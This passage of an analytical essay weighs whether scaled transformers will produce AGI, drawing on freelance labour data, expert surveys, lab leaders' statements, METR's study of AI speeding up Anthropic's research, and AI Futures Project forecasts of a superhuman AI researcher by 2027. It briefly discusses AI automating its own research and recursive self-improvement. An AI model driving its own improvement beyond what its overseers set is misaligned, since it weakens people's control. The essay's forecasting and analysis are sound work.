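AI should affect freelancers sooner than employees, because a client can stop placing orders without dismissing anyone. After the AI releases of 2022, freelancers in exposed occupations had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings, according to Brookings. In a later working paper, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers until March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also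 became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became better predictors. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that AI narrows the gap between highly skilled workers and less experienced ones who use it, so clients treat them as more interchangeable.

Other figures show larger declines. The data firm Vollna counted Upwork projects in 2025 and found 32% fewer in writing and 20% fewer in translation, according to Huxiu. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%. These raw counts include changes unrelated to AI, so they are weaker evidence about its effect than the UCLA comparison. Still, the larger fall in entry-level work is consistent with clients giving simple jobs to models.

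Upwork's management also said that AI was mainly affecting contracts of $500 or less. A lower human price raises the success rate needed to break even, but small jobs are often cheap to attempt and check, which lowers it. If a $60 product description costs $1 in model use and $10 to check, the model needs to succeed only 18% of the time, and it will probably do much better than that on such a simple job.

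AI creates some freelance work too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting and that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of projects. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reported that AI-related postings had about 52% higher fixed budgets than others in the same subcategory and month, but only 1.5% higher hourly rates. Hourly contracts for AI-related work involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so the larger budgets seem to come mainly from larger projects. The study doesn't show that adding AI to a project raised its budget.

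The evidence on white-collar employment is mixed. *AI and the Job Market* (Lorica, August 2026) concluded that AI was changing work faster than employment, with no sign of mass technological unemployment in broad measures. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that US occupations in which AI was highly applicable gained both jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. That period ended before models could run long projects, so the data can't show how current models will affect jobs and pay.

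Young workers seem to have fared worse. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites payroll data showing that early-career employment in highly exposed occupations fell sharply relative to that of older workers, while experienced workers' employment stayed broadly stable. Both findings can be true if employers keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. Total employment would then change slowly, even if AI had already taken over much of the work that beginners used to do.

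### Slow adoption as evidence about ability

Economic data arrive too late to show much about the newest models. In the $600 example, Fable 5 lost money in July and Fable 5.2 saved a little in November. The OpenAI and Upwork figures on budgets and hours end in April, before either model came out. Even a company that started using Fable 5.2 the day it was released would have had less than a month to reorganise work around it by early December.

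Models' ability also can't be the only limit on their use. Everyone who can buy a model has access to the same capabilities, yet Bick and colleagues found large differences in adoption between people who do very similar work. Measures of how well AI suits an occupation explained only part of the variation. Training, habit and employers' rules probably explain some of the rest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the pace of adoption to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

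Others see slow adoption as a sign that the models still lack something important. Companies regularly hire strangers, give them confidential files and train them for months. A model that could really do the same job would in some ways be easier to take on, because it could read the files in minutes and the company could run more copies when it got busy. If companies still prefer the stranger, perhaps it is because the model can't learn the job the way a person can. This fits Patel's experience of editors who kept improving while his AI tools did not.

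The argument is strongest for simple software-based work, where a company could switch to a model without changing much else. It is weaker where the law requires a person's signature, or where the company would have to rebuild its records before a model could use them. Even for simple software-based work, low use mostly suggests that models fall short of the professional standard. It is little evidence that they fall short of the lower threshold, because a model can pass that and still not be worth using.

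New companies could provide a better test, because they have no old procedures to change. In Import AI, Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so has a stake in the outcome, bets that organisations with few or no people will take over parts of the economy from people who work without AI. If models stayed well above break-even for several years and such companies still failed to win customers, organisational inertia would be a poor explanation, and the case that the models lacked some necessary ability would be much stronger.

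## What researchers, laboratories and forecasters expect

In the best-known survey on the subject, answered by early 2025, about three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that scaling would produce AGI, though they did not all mean the same thing by "AGI". The heads of the leading laboratories have mostly sounded more confident, but usually about the broad reading of "alone". One group of forecasters now gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

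### The AAAI survey

In a survey published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling would be enough to achieve AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The survey appeared in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 respondents, about 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

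The 76% probably doesn't cover all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If between 31% and 55% answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people.

AAAI asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", which doesn't quite match either the strict or the broad reading of "alone". By early 2025, current approaches already included RL and long reasoning, so the question was wider than the strict reading, but it left out new methods, which the broad reading allows. A researcher who expected AGI to be a transformer with a new way of learning from experience should therefore have answered "unlikely". The question also set no threshold for AGI, and The Decoder notes that the field has no agreed definition of AGI or test for it.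 Some respondents may have been thinking of a system that matches the average office worker, and others of one that outperforms every scientist.

Many respondents seemed to think that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, were missing. Nearly 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions believed that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Models have since become much better at reasoning, partly by writing and running programs, which are symbolic. These respondents could fairly claim to have been right about the method, but a transformer that writes its own programs still fits the broad reading, so their answer is a weaker objection to transformers than it seemed in 2025.

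The AAAI panel also listed long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events as weaknesses. Long-term planning looks like a much less serious weakness now that models run engineering projects for days, while the objections about the other two still stand. AAAI followed its report with video discussions, starting with one on AGI in December 2025 (AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025)), but a discussion among a few panel members can't show whether other researchers have changed their minds.

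A more recent expert report, the November 2026 edition of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, is also sceptical. It says that scaling is hitting limits, according to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's figures on its falling pretraining loss came out less than two weeks later, but they don't refute the report, because they don't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods.

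### What laboratory leaders and commentators claim

The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* collects remarks by several leaders of AI companies. Altman said that everything OpenAI was seeing suggested AGI would happen. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in late 2024 that the rate of improvement made it look as if "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". Both meant what their companies could build by any method, so their remarks concern the broad reading. Amodei has described the AI he expects as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which is far above the lower threshold. With weeks of 2026 left, the best model still falls short of an ordinary freelancer on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, so 2026 now looks too early for AI that capable.

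Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AGI might need one or two big innovations. He said his laboratory splits its effort equally between scaling and innovation because he is betting that it will need both. If AGI does need such innovations, scaling transformers alone would not produce it on the strict reading. On the broad reading, the answer depends on the innovation. A way for a transformer to keep learning on the job would fit that reading, while a network without attention would not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it is "hard to know what we need".

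The blog post makes a good point about overconfidence. Around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, some people thought AGI needed more than scale, and developers have since added reasoning models and tool use. Those advances might have come later if everyone had decided then that scale was enough.

OpenAI's leaders spoke to TIME for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026), published on August 26. According to the summary of ИноСМИ's Russian translation, *Open AI приблизила революцию в ИИ. Но следующий шаг будет очень рискованным* (2026), OpenAI claims it is already 80% of the way to AGI. That figure means little without a unit. If AGI means doing more than half of paid tasks, 80% of the way could be 40% of tasks. If it means doing all of them, 80% of the way would already be more than half. The remaining 20% could also take longer than the first 80%.

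Eight days later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays The New Stack's account of the briefing. Brockman admitted that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". When someone wanted to know if this was an official announcement, he replied that no contract hinged on the word any more and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That seems fair here, since no test result could have proved Brockman wrong.

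Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. It is roughly the professional standard applied to part of the economy, and it is well above the lower threshold for those tasks. He judges that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets his definition.

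Mollick's tests show what he means by "jagged". He asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps about planned park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Mollick said the plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had submitted it at the end of a semester. He stopped before the model tried to run the business, which he suspects would have needed a few hours of human work a week.

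In another test, Fable 5.2 rebuilt a hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it never identified one on its own. Models on CoworkerBench similarly missed failures when they had no checklist. Mollick chose the prompts himself, so his experiments can illustrate the gap but can't show how large it is.

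Marcus and Goertzel are harder to classify than their reputations suggest. Marcus felt vindicated by Astra's algebraic notes, but if a transformer can itself write symbolic models of the world, his view rules out only the strict reading. Goertzel said Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, but he is an AI researcher with several decades' experience. A model could be no better than experts in any field and still do most paid work better than the average person.

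### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The shortest forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. The most direct outside evidence comes from a METR study of Anthropic, described in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). A small METR team studied the company for 11 weeks from August to October 2026, with access to internal benchmark scores and data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

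METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

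Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors. Anthropic's own figures do point the same way. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR calculated from the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

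METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on individual researchers. In its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and it compared two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no AI.

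Comparing work done with and without AI has become difficult. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that their follow-up study became unreliable because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so leaving them out makes AI look less useful. A METR survey of 349 technical workers avoids that problem but relies on people's own estimates. The median worker reported that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, though METR sees reasons to doubt that the effect is that large.

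Making each researcher 1.7 times as productive would speed up a company's progress by a factor of less than 1.7, because experiments also need chips. For example, if progress grew with the square root of researchers' productivity while the number of chips stayed the same, researchers would have to become 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

Research also involves judgment, which models are weaker at. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's results for public models. Models kept improving at tasks with a clear measure of success. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot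 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An AI that runs experiments quickly but can't tell which ones are worth running would speed up research but couldn't take it over.

### A forecast that moved by more than a year

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has updated its forecasts several times in 2026. The April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), predicted when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone, called Automated Coder, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), made only small changes.

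In November the group reacted strongly to METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a harder milestone, Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company reaches when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They say such AI could automate all white-collar work, which puts it close to the upper threshold, at least for work on a computer.

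They took METR's estimates to mean that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly what one gets by crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
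|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

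The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. If METR's estimate that includes other companies' models is better, the same 80% share gives a speed-up of only about 1.3. The full model also tends to assume that AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026. That is doubtful because METR found that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful, although METR tested only public models and Anthropic has stronger ones.

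In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) is surprised that METR's result surprised anyone, because the laboratories had been reporting a speed-up for months. He points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that a lasting acceleration is visible only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for what its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration.

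The forecast's condition about a slowdown also matters. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays reports that Anthropic has paused training of its next model and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI has called for slower development without committing to specific measures. If a long delay follows, the milestones could arrive after 2027 even if the forecast was right about what was technically possible.

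The definitions of these milestones don't specify an architecture, so a hybrid network or something entirely new would satisfy them as well as a transformer would. A person could therefore accept every date and still doubt that transformers will reach the milestones.

### Why capable AI might change work slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree with the AI Futures Project mainly about what happens once AI is very capable. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than as a separate, superintelligent species. They said this view did not play down AI's impact.

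*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) charts views by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. Many AI chief executives take the power seriously but not the obstacles, since they expect superintelligence to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. They want institutions to reform without losing the stability they provide. They also want several kinds of defence against AI's risks, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

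They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. One reason is what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's November results, which Kapoor said didn't surprise him, give their view some support.

Their argument about organisations is weaker for AI research than for most work. A laboratory owns its models, doesn't need a client's permission to use them and employs people who are keen to try them. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year, according to Lorica, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The argument looks much stronger for organisations such as hospitals and law firms, which can't rebuild their procedures every time a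 new model comes out.

A transformer could pass the lower threshold next year even if Kapoor and colleagues are entirely right about the pace of change. Their doubt about open-ended tasks, however, is relevant to whether one will.

### If a transformer invents its successor

Suppose transformer-based systems take over a company's AI research and design a network that doesn't use attention and does most paid work better than the average person. It is unclear whether transformers were enough, because "produce AGI" can mean becoming AGI or inventing it.

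In this case, scaled transformers alone were not enough on the strict reading, whether "produce" means becoming AGI or inventing it. The research systems had almost certainly been trained with RL and worked in scaffolds, and the network that reached AGI had a different architecture. The broad reading allows RL and scaffolds, so the answer depends on the meaning of "produce". Becoming AGI is the more natural meaning. People invented the transformer, but that doesn't make a human brain a language model. Someone who runs a laboratory, though, may care more about whether AGI needs another human breakthrough, and here it didn't.

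A transformer-based system able to run a whole research programme might already do most office work better than the average person. If physical work doesn't count, transformers would then have been enough for the lower threshold before the successor existed, and the successor would matter only for the upper one.

| What happens | Strict reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A transformer with RL does most paid work, then invents a different network | No | Yes, for the lower threshold |
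| Transformers automate only AI research, and the different network they invent does the paid work | No | No, unless inventing AGI counts |
| Transformers find a better way to train transformers, and the result does the paid work | No | Yes |
| People invent a different network with some help from transformers | No | No |

METR's figures suggest that the division of work between people and AI in Anthropic's research is still closest to the last row. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI contributes about 0.7 of the 1.9, or 38% of the current pace. People would therefore probably contribute more than models to discovering a new architecture today.

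Models may be better suited to inventing architectures than to some other research, because part of the job is easy to check. A program can train two small networks on the same text and compare their losses. Predicting which of thousands of designs will keep its advantage at a far larger scale is harder. Each test at that scale is very expensive, and the prediction depends on the kind of judgment that METR found models lacked.

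If a successor to the transformer appeared, the public might not find out straight away. Anthropic's published account of training Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't name the architecture, and the company has an obvious reason to keep a better one secret. A forecaster who bet that the first AGI would be a transformer might not learn the result until the company that built it disclosed the architecture.
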